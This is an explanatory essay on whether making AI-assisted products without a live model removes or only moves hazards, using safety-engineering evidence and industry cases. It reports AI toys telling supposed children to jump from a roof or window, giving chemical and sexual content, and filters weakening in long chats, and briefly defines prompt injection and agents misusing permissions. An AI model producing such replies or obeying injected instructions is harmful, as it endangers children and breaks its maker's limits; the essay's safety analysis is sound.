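# When removing the live model from a product eliminates AI hazards and when it only moves them

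## What does it mean to remove the live model from a product?

A live model is an AI model that produces new output while someone is using the product that contains it. Chatbots, talking toys and writing assistants have one. Some makers advertise their products as safe because no model runs once the customer has the product, although AI helped them write the stories, draw the pictures or program the software. They are partly right, because a model that isn't running can't produce new output. But a dangerous mistake in a story stays dangerous even if the model that wrote it is no longer running. Whether removing the live model makes a product safer therefore depends on which harm is in question and what exactly the maker removed.

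### A model, and an app made with one

*What is AI?*, the OECD's guide to its definition of AI, describes a model as the core component of an AI system, the part that turns inputs into outputs. A language model is, roughly, a very large file of numbers and a program that does arithmetic with them. During training, the developer runs huge amounts of text through the model and adjusts the numbers until the model gets good at predicting the next word. Inference means running the trained model on an input to get an output, such as a bedtime story from a prompt.

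Build time is when people make a product, and run time is when people use it. Inference typically happens after deployment, but the OECD points out that it also happens during the build phase, often to evaluate a version of the model. So a product with no AI at run time may still have been made with AI.

Take an imaginary app with 300 illustrated bedtime stories for six-year-olds. It goes through six stages.

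1. Training. An AI company, usually not the app's maker, trains a language model. The app's maker has little say in what text went into it.
2. Generation. The maker's staff send prompts to the model and keep the drafts. Each draft is an artifact, meaning something a model produced that people go on using without the model.
3. Review. An editor reads the drafts, fixes some and throws others out. At five minutes a story, 300 stories take 25 hours, which one person can manage in a week.
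4. Packaging. Programmers put the stories into an app with menus and page-turning code, some of which a model may also have written, and release it.
5. Use. A child taps a cover and reads.
6. Update. The maker adds thirty stories for the holidays and corrects a few old ones.

Each update that adds stories is another build, and the earlier review doesn't cover the new stories. The OECD similarly says that when a model keeps learning after deployment, later adaptation may invalidate the assurances its developer gave at release.

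If this app used a live model, it would generate stories during the "use" stage. The editor couldn't spend a week reading them beforehand, because they wouldn't exist yet. An automatic filter could check them instead, but it would have only a second or so to act.

### Three claims that sound alike

"No live AI" can mean any of three things, and one may be true of a product even if the others aren't.

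1. Everything generated offline. Every AI-made item that a user can meet in the product existed in its final form before release. An update counts as a new release. A story that a server writes overnight for one particular child does not.
2. No inference at run time. No model runs on any input while a person is using the product. It makes no difference whether the model would sit on the phone, on the maker's server or at another company, or whether its job would be writing, recognising speech, ranking or filtering.
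3. No free-text input. The product has no channel through which users can enter words of their own choosing, typed or spoken.

The story app can satisfy these in any combination:

| Version of the app | Everything offline? | No inference at run time? | No free text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child taps a cover and reads a stored story | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Child types "dragon" and a keyword search finds stored stories | Yes | Yes | No |
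| A model picks the next stored story from the child's past taps | Yes | No | Yes |
| Child asks aloud, and a speech-recognition model finds a stored story | Yes | No | No |
| A model writes a new story overnight from the day's taps | No | Yes | Yes |
| Child types a wish at bedtime, and a model writes the story while she sleeps | No | Yes | No |
| Child taps "dragon" and "castle", and a model writes the story on the spot | No | No | Yes |
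| Child chats with a storytelling character | No | No | No |

All eight rows describe apps that somebody could build, so none of the claims follows from the other two. Appearances are a poor guide here. The dragon-and-castle version has nothing in it except pictures to tap, and it runs a live model every single time. The keyword version has a text box like a chatbot's and is really a library catalogue. (If its programmers swap the keyword search for one that compares meanings, they will probably use a small model to do it, and the app drops two rows down the table even though every story is still the same.)

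Versions that generate the story overnight are harder to classify. The model is idle while the child reads, so the maker can honestly claim that there is no inference at run time, but the child may still be the first person to read the story.

### Why makers want the model out

Toys best show why removing the live model is attractive. An AI toy is a plush animal or robot with a microphone, an internet connection and a voice-based chatbot. Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, tested three of them (Grem, Bondu and Miko 3) for its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026). The testers used accounts with stated ages from 6 to 13, asked some set questions, and otherwise played freely. They rated 27% of the toys' outputs as not appropriate for children, even though all three toys had guardrails around sensitive topics.

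The individual failures are more informative than the percentage. A tester with an eight-year-old's account told Miko 3 about jumping off a bunk bed and asked where else to jump from. It suggested places including "your roof, or a window", with a reminder to be safe. Bondu explained the origin of "420", the cannabis slang, to a supposed six-year-old. It also responded well to a series of self-harm statements and flagged them for parents, but in a following exchange it gave guidance about hazardous household chemicals and flagged nothing. Other errors were less serious, such as a confident wrong answer about the most common elements in the Milky Way. Common Sense Media attributes the failures to how these toys are developed. The model is trained on adult internet content and child-safety layers are added afterwards, which leaves gaps that unexpected questions can expose.

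The 27% figure is presumably higher than a child at play would get, because it comes from three toys' replies to adult testers, who sometimes asked about sensitive subjects on purpose. In Common Sense Media's own poll, only 4% of parents whose children use AI toys reported that the toy had said something inappropriate. The organisation concludes that the actual rate is much higher, but the 27% is a share of replies while the 4% is a share of families, and a third of those parents weren't sure either way.

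Still, the case for removing the model holds even if the figure is far below 27%. Suppose one reply in a thousand is bad and a child hears fifty replies a day. After a month she has heard 1,500, and if the failures are independent, the chance of at least one bad reply is 1 − 0.999^1500, or about 78%. A maker with tens of thousands of customers can count on at least one bad reply every day.

Repairs also don't reliably hold. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested seven chatbot toys for its November 2026 report. According to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026), two of them, the GoLabs AI Panda and Alilo's plastic bunny, talked about sex in explicit terms and helped testers find things like knives around the house, and their filters grew weaker the longer a conversation ran. The bunny had also failed the year before, after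 which its maker announced a rigorous review. Filters can also misfire. *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a plush toy for three-year-olds that answered a question about sex with a self-harm crisis message.

A maker can improve a live model a good deal. In 2025, FoloToy's Kumma bear would hold long conversations about sex, but in the 2026 tests it cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. The maker still can't read the replies before the child hears them, whereas the editor of the 300 stories can read them in advance.

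A live model can also limit where a toy is sold. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reported that Amazon removed a number of children's chatbot toys from its store in early December 2026. California and New York have passed temporary sales bans that take effect in early 2027.

### Hazard, risk and exposure

A hazard is a source of possible harm. Risk is how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. Exposure is contact between a person and the hazard. Bleach under the sink is a hazard, and a toddler touching or swallowing it is exposure. The risk depends on how likely that is and how badly the toddler would be hurt. A lock on the cupboard lowers the risk by making exposure less likely, but the hazard is still there.

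Engineers who analyse whole systems define hazards somewhat differently. STAMP/STPA, the family of methods named in the title of *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), treats accidents as failures of control. It defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. The wording of the hazard matters a great deal for products without a live model. If the model itself is the hazard, removing it eliminates the hazard by definition, but if the hazard is "a child receives dangerous advice", the model was only one way that could happen.

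*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists hazardous states, only some of which require a running model. One that does is an AI system working faster than its overseers can notice and step in. Another, AI output that people use without effective independent verification, can occur even when the output is a printed book. The hazards below are therefore states and sources of harm, and the presence of a model does not count as a hazard in itself.

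### The hierarchy of controls

Workplace safety has a standard ranking of protective measures, the hierarchy of controls. The CDC's version, *Hierarchy of Controls*, has five levels. Elimination comes first and removes the source of the hazard, for example by changing a process so that nobody uses a toxic chemical. Substitution replaces the source with something safer, as when a printer switches from solvent-based inks to plant-based ones. Engineering controls, such as ventilation, keep the hazard away from the worker. Administrative controls change how people work, for example by rotating jobs to limit each person's time near the hazard. Personal protective equipment, such as gloves or a respirator, comes last.

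Controls rank higher when they depend less on people's continuing effort. The CDC explains that with elimination, no exposure can occur. The top three levels work without much human effort, while administrative controls and protective equipment need continuing work from employees and supervisors. The next section considers how much evidence supports this ranking. Machine designers have a similar rule in the safety standard EN ISO 12100, which sets out three steps in a fixed order. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes the first step as inherently safe design, which avoids hazards or limits their risks from the start.

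Removing the live model eliminates the hazards that need a running model, and elimination is the top level of control. For the text of the stories, the change looks more like substitution, because stored sentences replace newly generated ones, and the CDC advises comparing a substitute's new risks with the original ones. The editor's 25 hours of reading are an administrative control, the second level from the bottom, and the safety of the app's content depends on her attention.

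### Eight hazards

These are the hazards to score for each design.

- Unpredictable output. The product can produce something that nobody has seen before the user sees it.
- Manipulation through input. A user, or a stranger whose text reaches the model, steers it into doing what its maker forbade. This includes prompt injection, in which a model obeys an instruction hidden in text that it was only supposed to process.
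- Leakage of user data. What users say or do reaches people who shouldn't have it. R.J. Cross of PIRG told Giella that sound from AI toys may go to the toymaker, probably to the AI company behind it, and perhaps to other companies as well.
- Attachment through open-ended conversation. Common Sense Media's testers told Miko 3 they might have a crush on it, and it played along.
- False or harmful content, from wrong astronomy to advice about windows.
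- Faulty code. A model may have written part of the software, with bugs or security holes in it.
- Outdated content. Something was true, or safe to recommend, on the day a model wrote it and no longer is.
- Misbehaviour by the model while it runs. A model with permission to send messages, spend money or change files uses that permission in ways nobody approved.

### Four verdicts

We classify each hazard as eliminated, reduced, displaced or untouched. To decide, we ask how the harm could still reach a user after the live model is removed.

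A hazard is "eliminated" if there is no way left for the harm to happen and nobody has to do anything to keep it that way. It is "reduced" if the old route to the harm is still open but the harm has become less likely or less severe, usually because a filter, a setting or a person limits it.

"Displaced" means that the harm can now enter at an earlier stage, take another form or come through another supplier. For example, the story app could repeat the danger in Miko 3's advice about the window. A model might draft a tale at build time whose hero leaps from a bedroom window and flies, and an editor tired from reviewing over 200 other stories that week might approve it. Miko 3 gave its advice to one tester, but the story would go to every child with the app. That makes it a common-cause failure, one fault that harms many people because they all receive the same faulty item. On the other hand,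 the editor had a chance to catch the story, and the maker can delete it for everyone in the next update. Displacement can therefore leave users better or worse off, depending on the details.

A hazard is "untouched" if it never depended on the live model. Daily Voice reported that in PIRG's tests, a robotic pet from Ropet unexpectedly took photos of a researcher, even in a mode that is supposed to prevent new photos. Making the pet mute would not affect its camera.

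One change to a product can produce different verdicts for different hazards. The Miko 3, for example, has a setting that lets a family entirely turn off the chatbot on a robot they already own. This addresses attachment through open-ended conversation while the chatbot is off, but a parent has to find the setting and keep the chatbot off even when the child wants it back. The verdict for that hazard is therefore "reduced", whereas it would be "eliminated" if the same robot were sold without a chatbot. Any hazard from the camera used for optional facial recognition remains unless the setting turns that off too.

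## How good is the evidence for the hierarchy of controls?

The distinction between "eliminated" and "reduced" hazards relies on the hierarchy of controls, which the CDC presents as an order of "general effectiveness". Injury records support the idea that changing equipment usually works better than asking people to be careful. There is much less evidence for the exact order of the five levels, and almost none on whether elimination works better than the levels just below it.

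### What happened to injury rates

*Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) is a review for the Campbell Collaboration, a network that publishes systematic reviews of social programmes. It covers 100 studies of 120 interventions, from safety lectures to a redesigned paper mill. Sixteen studies were randomised trials, 30 compared workplaces before and after a change with workplaces that hadn't made it, and 54 followed injury figures over time, often for only one group. The reviewers rated 38 of the interventions as high quality, 32 as moderate and 50 as low. Their searches ended in July 2015, and the studies deal with subjects such as needles, chainsaws and patient lifts.

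Most of the results are odds ratios. An odds ratio of 1 means that an intervention made no difference, and 0.5 means that it halved the odds of an injury. In controlled studies with up to a year of follow-up, the odds ratio was 0.28 for engineering controls (uncertainty range 0.10 to 0.75) and 0.90 for teaching (0.56 to 1.46, so teaching may have had no effect).

That is a big gap, but the 0.28 combines only two studies. One tested a redesigned container for used hospital needles and blades. Injuries involving the container fell steeply (odds ratio 0.18), but needle and blade injuries overall fell much less (0.85), presumably because most of them happened away from the container. The other study tested a safer box cutter among young, inexperienced workers. Its result was 0.51, with a range that includes no effect. A randomised trial of safety needles, which the reviewers kept separate, had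 an equally inconclusive result of 0.72.

The container example is a useful warning for AI products. A maker could remove nearly all the harm that comes through a live model and barely reduce total harm, if most of the harm reaches users in other ways.

West Virginia's logging industry offers a more direct comparison of equipment and instruction. Some companies replaced much of their dangerous chainsaw work with feller-bunchers, which are tree-cutting machines, and their odds of injury fell to 0.27 times those in the rest of the industry. The machines weren't assigned at random, so the companies that bought them may have differed in other ways. The state also had a safety initiative that left loggers doing the dangerous work but provided site visits, incentives and eight hours of training for company representatives. Its odds ratio was 1.00, which means no measured difference in the odds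 of injury, but that estimate is very imprecise (0.44 to 2.27).

### When workers could still use the old equipment

Dyreborg and colleagues conclude that engineering controls work best when they don't require a "decision-to-use", meaning that they protect people without anyone having to choose the safer option. Their evidence comes mostly from healthcare.

| What changed | Could staff carry on the old way? | Injury rate compared with before | Uncertainty range |
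|---|---|---|---|
| Safety butterfly needles | No, the old ones were gone | 0.20 | 0.07 to 0.55 |
| Safety needles in place of conventional ones | No, the old ones were gone | 0.49 | 0.43 to 0.56 |
| Safety syringes and needle-free drips in an 800-bed Texas hospital | Yes | 0.78 | 0.65 to 0.93 |
| Ceiling lifts for patients in three care facilities | Yes | 0.56 | 0.47 to 0.67 |
| Mobile patient lifts in a medical centre | Yes | 1.01 | 0.79 to 1.29 |

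In the first three rows, injuries fell by half or more where the employer took the old needles away, but by only 22% in Texas, where staff could still use the old devices.

The evidence on lifts is harder to interpret. When a community hospital introduced the same kind of mobile lift as the medical centre, injuries dropped at once, to 0.56. But few staff used the lifts, and the hospital's owner had started charging each clinical unit for its injuries, so the reviewers suspect that people reported fewer of them. The ceiling lifts do seem to have worked, even though nurses can ignore those too. Dyreborg and colleagues list ceiling lifts in one place among the controls that work independently of human behaviour, and in another among those that workers must decide to use.

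The reviewers also pooled the studies that followed injuries over time. The pooled figure was 0.58 for controls that protect people automatically and 0.55 for controls that staff have to activate. The reviewers read this as a sign that automatic controls work better, but the figures show no such difference. Automatic controls did better in the controlled studies, at 0.31, but the reviewers give no figure from those studies for staff-activated controls. The decision-to-use finding is probably right, but it rests on a handful of hospitals and a sensible explanation, which is too little evidence to treat it as a measured law.

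### Elimination against the next levels

The review can't show that elimination is better than substitution, or that substitution is better than a barrier, because Dyreborg and colleagues put all three into one category called engineering controls. Taking away conventional needles is in there, and so are the tree-cutting machines. The category even includes a second pair of surgical gloves and a new uniform for New York firefighters, which most people would call protective equipment, the bottom level of the ranking. The gloves and the uniform did well, at 0.33 and 0.36. (Head burns, which the uniform couldn't prevent, also fell by 40%, so the fires themselves may have changed.)

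Logic supports ranking elimination first, since a hazard that is completely gone can't injure anyone. But a manager can't tell from this whether the hazard is really gone or what has replaced it. The *European Code Against Cancer, 5th edition*, for example, warns that a replacement for a carcinogen may escape regulation only because nobody has studied it properly.

The evidence on administrative controls is even thinner, because the review includes only two such interventions. Liquor stores that adopted measures such as safer cash handling and better lighting had fewer robberies, while new precautions for critical care nurses made no significant difference to their main source of exposure to infected blood. The reviewers call this insufficient evidence. The review therefore provides little evidence for or against relying on the editor who reads 300 bedtime stories before release. Her position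 near the bottom of the ranking is a reason to check how well she catches mistakes, but it doesn't show that she misses them.

It is also unclear how long the benefits last. For follow-up beyond three years, the reviewers found only limited evidence of a small effect from engineering controls, not counting the tree-cutting machines, which they assessed separately.

### The objection from hospitals

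Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017), in *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, argue that applying the ranking directly adds little value in hospitals. They studied four British hospital teams that had looked for hazards on their own wards before anything went wrong. Two teams worked on medication safety, one on sepsis and one on blood clots. Of the 42 controls the teams planned, 35 were administrative, 6 were engineering controls and 1 was a substitution (a single standard pump in place of several devices for preventing clots).

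Two of the researchers sorted the controls independently and disagreed about six of them, so the boundaries between levels aren't obvious even to specialists. One engineering control, a piece of prescribing software, required a pharmacist to check each prescription before releasing it. But a pharmacist can click the button without reading the prescription carefully. A publishing system that blocks every story until an editor approves it has the same limitation.

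Liberati and colleagues object that the ranking sorts controls by their visible type and ignores their quality. "Training" can mean a lecture or a realistic group simulation, and the ranking treats both as weak. Dyreborg and colleagues' own data back this up rather well. A Swedish telephone company tried several ways of getting its drivers to have fewer accidents. A safety campaign had an odds ratio of 1.39, which is worse than doing nothing, although chance could explain it. Driver training got 0.60, and small-group discussions got 0.53. All of these try to change behaviour, yet the results are far apart. (The company had also agreed to follow up the drivers' suggestions, which may have helped the discussions.)

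They also complain that the ranking doesn't account for how well a control fits the problem. If staff make a mistake because they don't know a procedure, teaching it to them may help more than a physical barrier. The needle container also shows why fit matters, since it was an excellent control but addressed only a small part of the problem.

Finally, they argue that the ranking leaves out the organisation around a control, such as whether managers support it and whether staff accept it. The unused patient lifts fit this objection, and so does a Norwegian metalworking company that made eye protection compulsory. The company gave workers who broke the rule two warnings and then fired them. Eye injuries fell 93%, from 6.09 to 0.42 per million working hours, and were still low ten years later. The company had combined protective equipment with a rule, the two lowest levels of the hierarchy.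 Its success also depended on staying willing to dismiss people for a decade, the kind of continuing effort for which the hierarchy ranks these controls low.

These objections are good reasons not to read the ranking as a score, but they don't show that the hospitals chose well. Liberati and colleagues classified the 42 controls without measuring what happened to patients, so we don't know how well the 35 administrative controls worked.

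More recent hospital research has the same gap. *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking* (Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 incident reports from an English mental health service. Administrative controls made up 82% of the recommendations in the older style of report and 89% in the newer one. The researchers call these the least effective kind of control, but they took that judgement from the hierarchy, so their figures can't test whether it is correct.

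Challinor and colleagues usefully suggest that engineering controls suit stable hazards and standard processes better than psychiatric care, where hazards emerge unexpectedly and staff have to use their judgement. By that standard, a stored story is an easier case for engineering controls than a live conversation, because the story's words stay the same.

### Earlier attempts to apply the ranking to software

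Software developers have borrowed the hierarchy before. Wayne's *The Hierarchy of Controls (or how to stop devs from dropping prod)* applies all five levels to an accident he caused as a junior developer. He had one window open for his local test system and another for the system customers were using. He typed a command into the wrong window and destroyed the live database.

Eliminating the hazard would have meant having no live database, which isn't practical. Substitution might mean giving developers a read-only copy. Permissions that block the destructive command are an engineering control, and a rule against juniors using the live system is an administrative control. For protective equipment, the closest equivalent Wayne could find was a red background for dangerous windows.

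Wayne's most useful observation is that programmers can often turn a rule into an engineering control with little effort. His team had a rule about releasing new versions only at quiet times of day, so they changed the release program so that it wouldn't run at busy times. In a factory, a change like that might require a new machine. But Wayne adds in a footnote that the program had an option to override this. He also warns that controls can create hazards, for instance when strict access rules slow down someone trying to fix an emergency.

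*Tuning the Stochastic Machine* (2026) applies similar thinking to AI by ranking ways of controlling code that a language model writes. Type systems, which reject whole classes of error before a program runs, rank highest. Tests on large numbers of automatically generated inputs come next, followed by tests on a few chosen examples. Constrained decoding, which restricts the model to output that fits a fixed grammar, ranks below those. Instructions in ordinary language come last, because the model may not follow them. The paper recommends moving every guarantee as far up this list as possible.

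*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) makes an even sharper distinction for AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as email or a file system. Telling an agent not to misuse a tool lowers the probability of misuse, though an attacker may be able to raise it again, whereas removing the tool reduces that probability to zero. The logic is sound, and it matches the decision-to-use finding, with a model in place of the nurse. But the probability is zero only for that tool and only while the agent lacks it, and in the paper's design, software selects the agent's tools again at every step.

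None of this is comparable to the injury data for needles. *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards*, a scoping review of AI hazards to workers, found that the literature on how well controls work is sparse and mostly reflects opinion and experience.

### What carries over to products without a live model

The argument about who has to choose doesn't depend on anything specific to needles, so it should also apply to software, even though the hospital percentages won't. If parents can disable a chatbot in a settings menu, someone still has to choose the safer option, as in a ward that stocks both safety needles and the old ones. A toy sold without a chatbot removes that choice, as a ward does when it stops stocking the old needles.

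Removing a live model from a product isn't as permanent as removing a physical hazard. A hospital that throws out its old needles can buy more, but somebody has to order them and restock the wards, and the nurses would notice. The maker of a story app can add a live model to every copy overnight with a remote update. If the stories come from the maker's server, it may not even need to update the app, and a child who taps the same cover would get a story that no editor had read.

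Removing the model therefore takes the decision away from families but leaves it with the maker, who has to keep deciding not to put the model back. For the most capable AI systems, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, want developers to eliminate hazards where they can before reducing the remaining risks. They also insist that a system's safety argument should cover its whole life, from early development until it goes out of use, and criticise arguments that concentrate on release.

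The less the maker can update a product without a live model, the more durable the claim that a hazard has been eliminated. That claim is stronger for a toy with three hundred stories on a fixed memory chip and no internet connection than for an app with the same stories that updates itself. But if a story on the chip turns out to be dangerous, the maker has to recall the toys.

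## When other industries removed a hazard at its source, did the harm disappear or move?

Usually the harm partly disappeared and partly moved. In 1977 Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the chemical company ICI, gave a lecture called "What you don't have, can't leak", a title that sums up the case for removing hazards at their source. But the argument applies only to the hazard that was removed. The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012), a study of a pesticide plant in West Virginia, advises engineers to check whether a change reduces risk or transfers it elsewhere, possibly increasing the total.

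Three of the four cases below are attempts to remove a hazard: carbon monoxide from household gas, concentrated potassium from hospital wards, and chlorine gas from water-treatment plants. In the other, a pharmacy sent out contaminated injections, which shows what can go wrong when one supplier prepares a product for many clinics.

### Carbon monoxide in household gas

Gas companies used to make household gas from coal, and it contained poisonous carbon monoxide. Between the 1950s and the 1990s, suppliers in at least 14 countries took the carbon monoxide out or switched to natural gas. Families didn't have to do anything to be protected. Suicides involving household gas fell steeply, but researchers still disagree about how many lives the change saved.

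*Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (Lim, Buckley and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 62 studies of restrictions on poisons. For household gas, it compared the suicide rate one year before the change with the rate ten years after, or the nearest available years. Each rate ratio is the later rate divided by the earlier one, so 0.10 means a 90% fall and 1.25 means a 25% rise.

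| Place | Gas suicides | Suicides by all other methods | Uncertainty range for other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | 0.07 | 1.28 | 1.22 to 1.34 |
| Scotland | 0.10 | 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.84 |
| Northern Ireland | 0.19 | 1.24 | 0.82 to 1.89 |
| Netherlands | 0.03 | 1.66 | 1.51 to 1.83 |
| Belgium | 0.13 | 1.39 | 1.35 to 1.44 |
| West Germany | 0.03 | 1.26 | 1.23 to 1.29 |
| Austria (under-20s in Vienna only) | 0.09 | 0.87 | 0.64 to 1.17 |
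| Switzerland | 0.48 | 0.89 | 0.81 to 0.97 |
| Denmark | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.72 to 0.84 |
| Japan | 0.82 | 1.25 | 1.22 to 1.27 |
| United States | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.97 to 1.01 |
| Australia | 0.42 | 1.28 | 1.18 to 1.39 |

The reviewers count England and Wales separately, which makes 13 countries. Gas suicides fell in all of them. Suicides by other methods rose in eight, fell in two (Switzerland and Denmark) and didn't clearly change in three (Northern Ireland, Austria and the United States).

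Substitution, meaning that people who would have died by gas died in another way instead, may explain part of the eight rises, but most are too big for it to explain fully. In the Netherlands, gas suicides fell by 13.6 per million people between 1962 and 1973, while suicides by other methods rose by 34.2 per million. Even if every one of those gas suicides had been replaced by a suicide by another method, that would account for only 40% of the rise. Something else caused the rest, and it might have caused that 40% as well. In West Germany, Belgium, Japan and Australia, the rise was between two and ten times as large as the fall.

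Unemployment is one possible explanation for the rise in suicides by methods other than gas. Kreitman and Platt, in *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*, found that these suicides closely followed unemployment between 1955 and 1980, with a correlation of 0.88 (1 would be a perfect match). Any two things that rise over the same years will correlate well, so this doesn't show that unemployment caused the rise, but it does show that unemployment is a serious alternative to substitution as an explanation.

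In Scotland, gas suicides fell by 40 per million between 1962 and 1975, but other suicides rose by about 31 per million, so substitution could have offset up to three-quarters of the reduction. Substitution could still have occurred where other suicides fell, as in Denmark, because several other restrictions introduced there in the same period probably reduced suicides by other methods.

Lim and colleagues also looked for substitution across 29 restrictions on various poisons. Complete substitution would give a line through the data a slope of −1. The actual slope was −0.06 (uncertainty range −0.25 to 0.14), and they concluded that the changes in other methods were coincidental. This evidence is weaker than it looks because suicide rates by other methods vary widely for many reasons. The reviewers put those rates on the horizontal axis, so the variation flattens the line even if some substitution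 is real.

Researchers disagree even about England and Wales, probably the most famous example. *The coal gas story* (Kreitman, 1976) found that suicides by other methods had generally increased, markedly so in some groups. *Method availability and the prevention of suicide* (Gunnell, Middleton and Frankel, 2000) found that a rise in one other method partly offset the fall in gas suicides among women and younger men. Among older men the offset was slight, and suicides by the remaining methods fell too. *An Urgent Need to Restrict Access to Pesticides Based on Human Lethality* (Miller and Bhalla, 2010) lists both papers among its references but describes a 30% fall in the UK suicide rate with no compensating increase.

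The figures that Lim and colleagues collected can support either account. In one study, suicides by other methods in England and Wales rose by only about 5% between 1962–63 and 1970–71, while the total suicide rate fell by a third. The 28% rise in the table comes from a different study. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025), a recent overview of 20 reviews, didn't settle the matter. It reports that Lim and colleagues found no overall evidence of substitution, but concludes that there was evidence of it for gas.

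These researchers all agree that gas suicides fell enormously. The carbon monoxide hazard in household gas counts as eliminated, and in England and Wales the larger harm, suicide, also fell. In the Netherlands, gas suicides fell by 97% while total suicides rose by 31%, so measuring only gas suicides would be misleading. Total suicides might have risen even more if the gas had stayed poisonous. Similarly, a company that removes a chatbot from its product can truthfully report that the chatbot's harmful replies have stopped, but this would be true even if all its users had moved to other chatbots.

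### Concentrated potassium on hospital wards

Hospitals give potassium chloride through a drip to patients whose potassium is dangerously low. Traditionally the drug came as a concentrate that a nurse diluted on the ward, and a mistake could kill the patient. American hospitals reported ten deaths from such mistakes in 1996 and 1997.

*Introducing a change in hospital policy using FMEA methodology* (Ofek, Magnezi and colleagues, 2016) describes how Assaf Harofeh Medical Center, an Israeli hospital with more than 800 beds, removed the concentrate from the routine stock of ordinary wards and gave them ready-diluted solutions instead. The hospital had already been keeping the concentrate in separate cupboards with warning stickers. The pharmacy and critical care units continued to stock it after the change.

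A team of doctors, nurses, a pharmacist and managers listed what could go wrong with the new solutions. They used failure mode and effects analysis, which gives each possible failure a score for how often it might happen, how bad it would be and how likely people are to miss it. Multiplying the three scores gives the failure's priority. The team found 13 ways to fail and decided to deal first with those scoring above 300, of which they counted six:

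- The solution might be unsafe for some patients, such as people with heart or kidney disease who need to limit their fluids. This had the highest score, 600.
- Solutions containing sugar could raise a diabetic patient's blood sugar.
- There were only two base fluids, and neither might suit the patient.
- There were only three concentrations.
- None of them suited a sudden, severe shortage of potassium.
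- Staff could pick the wrong product from a cupboard full of similar ones.

(The scoring isn't entirely reliable. The cupboard problem has scores of 4, 5 and 9, which multiply to 180, but its published total is 324.)

Most of these problems arose because the solutions were standard. With the concentrate, a nurse could mix whatever strength the doctor ordered in whatever fluid suited the patient. To address four of the six problems, the hospital let the pharmacy supply special solutions on prescription, including the concentrate for sudden, severe cases. Because the pharmacy closed at night, one critical care department kept a stock for the other wards to use. The concentrate was still in the hospital, but fewer people could get it, and they needed a reason to do so.

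It is unclear how many patients got the new solutions. About four months after the switch, the hospital surveyed 326 patients on a single day and found 28 receiving potassium by drip. According to the abstract, 22 of the 28 received the ready-made solution and 6 received diluted concentrate, but the results section reverses these numbers. Either the new solutions had replaced the concentrate for almost four-fifths of these patients, or most of them still depended on somebody diluting it correctly.

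The survey found one patient on the wrong treatment. Out of habit, a doctor had prescribed a concentration that wasn't among the new products, though a very similar one was, and the nurse followed the order. This is another example of the decision-to-use problem, since staff could still use the old method.

Ofek and colleagues say that the hospital had several potassium incidents before the change and no reported ones in the two years after it. That is encouraging, but reports from one hospital are weak evidence about rare accidents, and reports can understate harm. Kurttila, Saano and Laaksonen (2026), in *Evaluating the Severity of Reported Potassium-Related Errors and Developing Safeguards*, asked experts to reassess 47 potassium errors from Finnish intensive care units. The experts agreed with the original severity rating for only 25 of them, and when they disagreed, they usually thought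 the harm was worse.

International guidance favours ready-made potassium on ordinary wards but lets critical care keep the concentrate after a careful risk assessment. Staff in those Finnish units, where the concentrate stayed, reported 440 potassium incidents between 2007 and 2017. A third involved the wrong concentration. Another quarter involved the wrong medicine, mostly because someone had picked up potassium chloride by mistake, and one patient died after a mix-up between similar names. Nothing suggests that safer wards made intensive care more dangerous, but the hazard there remains. A hospital can therefore truthfully say it has removed concentrated potassium from its wards while still keeping it in intensive care.

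### Contaminated steroid injections

Ready-made solutions also move the mixing from the ward to a factory, where one mistake can spoil a whole batch. The Israeli hospital reported no such mistake, but American clinics had this problem with a different drug in 2012.

The New England Compounding Center, a pharmacy in Massachusetts, made a steroid that clinics injected to treat chronic pain. It shipped 17,675 vials from three batches contaminated with mould to 75 facilities in 23 states, potentially exposing 13,534 people. *Fungal infections associated with contaminated methylprednisolone injections* (2013) reports that officials had counted 749 infections and 61 deaths by July 2013.

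This is a common-cause failure. A clinic could follow every rule for giving injections and still inject mould, because the mistake had happened months earlier in another state. The vials also became more dangerous in storage, probably because they had no preservative to stop the fungus growing. In one lot, the estimated infection rate was 1.6 cases per 1,000 millilitres in the first week of use and would have reached 419 by the time clinics finished the last vials. The advice in an app's story can similarly go out of date, and then every copy is wrong at once.

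The outbreak also shows the great advantage of batches, which is that they can be traced. The vials had lot numbers, and the pharmacy's shipping records showed where each lot had gone. On 25 September 2012, officials told the pharmacy which three lots they suspected, and it recalled them the next day. On 28 September, health departments began contacting everyone who might have received an injection. By 19 October they had reached more than 99% of them.

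*Estimated Deaths and Illnesses Averted During Fungal Meningitis Outbreak* (Smith, Derado and colleagues, 2015), a CDC study, estimates that the response prevented 153 cases of meningitis or stroke and 124 deaths (range 98 to 211). Clinics had already used about 89% of the steroid before the recall, including all of the oldest lot, which limits how much of this benefit can be credited to the recall.

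Roughly two-thirds of the estimated 124 deaths averted came from finding people who had already had the injection, and the rest came from the recall. Of the patients diagnosed by 4 October, before most of the publicity and treatment advice, 28% died within 60 days. Applying that rate to the 153 cases the recall prevented gives about 43 deaths averted. Applying it to the 290 later patients who survived gives another 81, which Smith and colleagues attribute to earlier diagnosis and treatment. That second number may be too high, because the later patients were less ill at diagnosis and some might have recovered anyway.

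A company that sells stored AI content can recall a bad item and notify the people who received it if it numbers its items and records who received which version. If one of the 300 bedtime stories turns out to be dangerous, the maker can recall it by deleting it in the next update, but it needs those records to tell the parents of children who have already read it. The records are also user data, which could be leaked. With a live model there is no batch to recall, because the next child gets different words.

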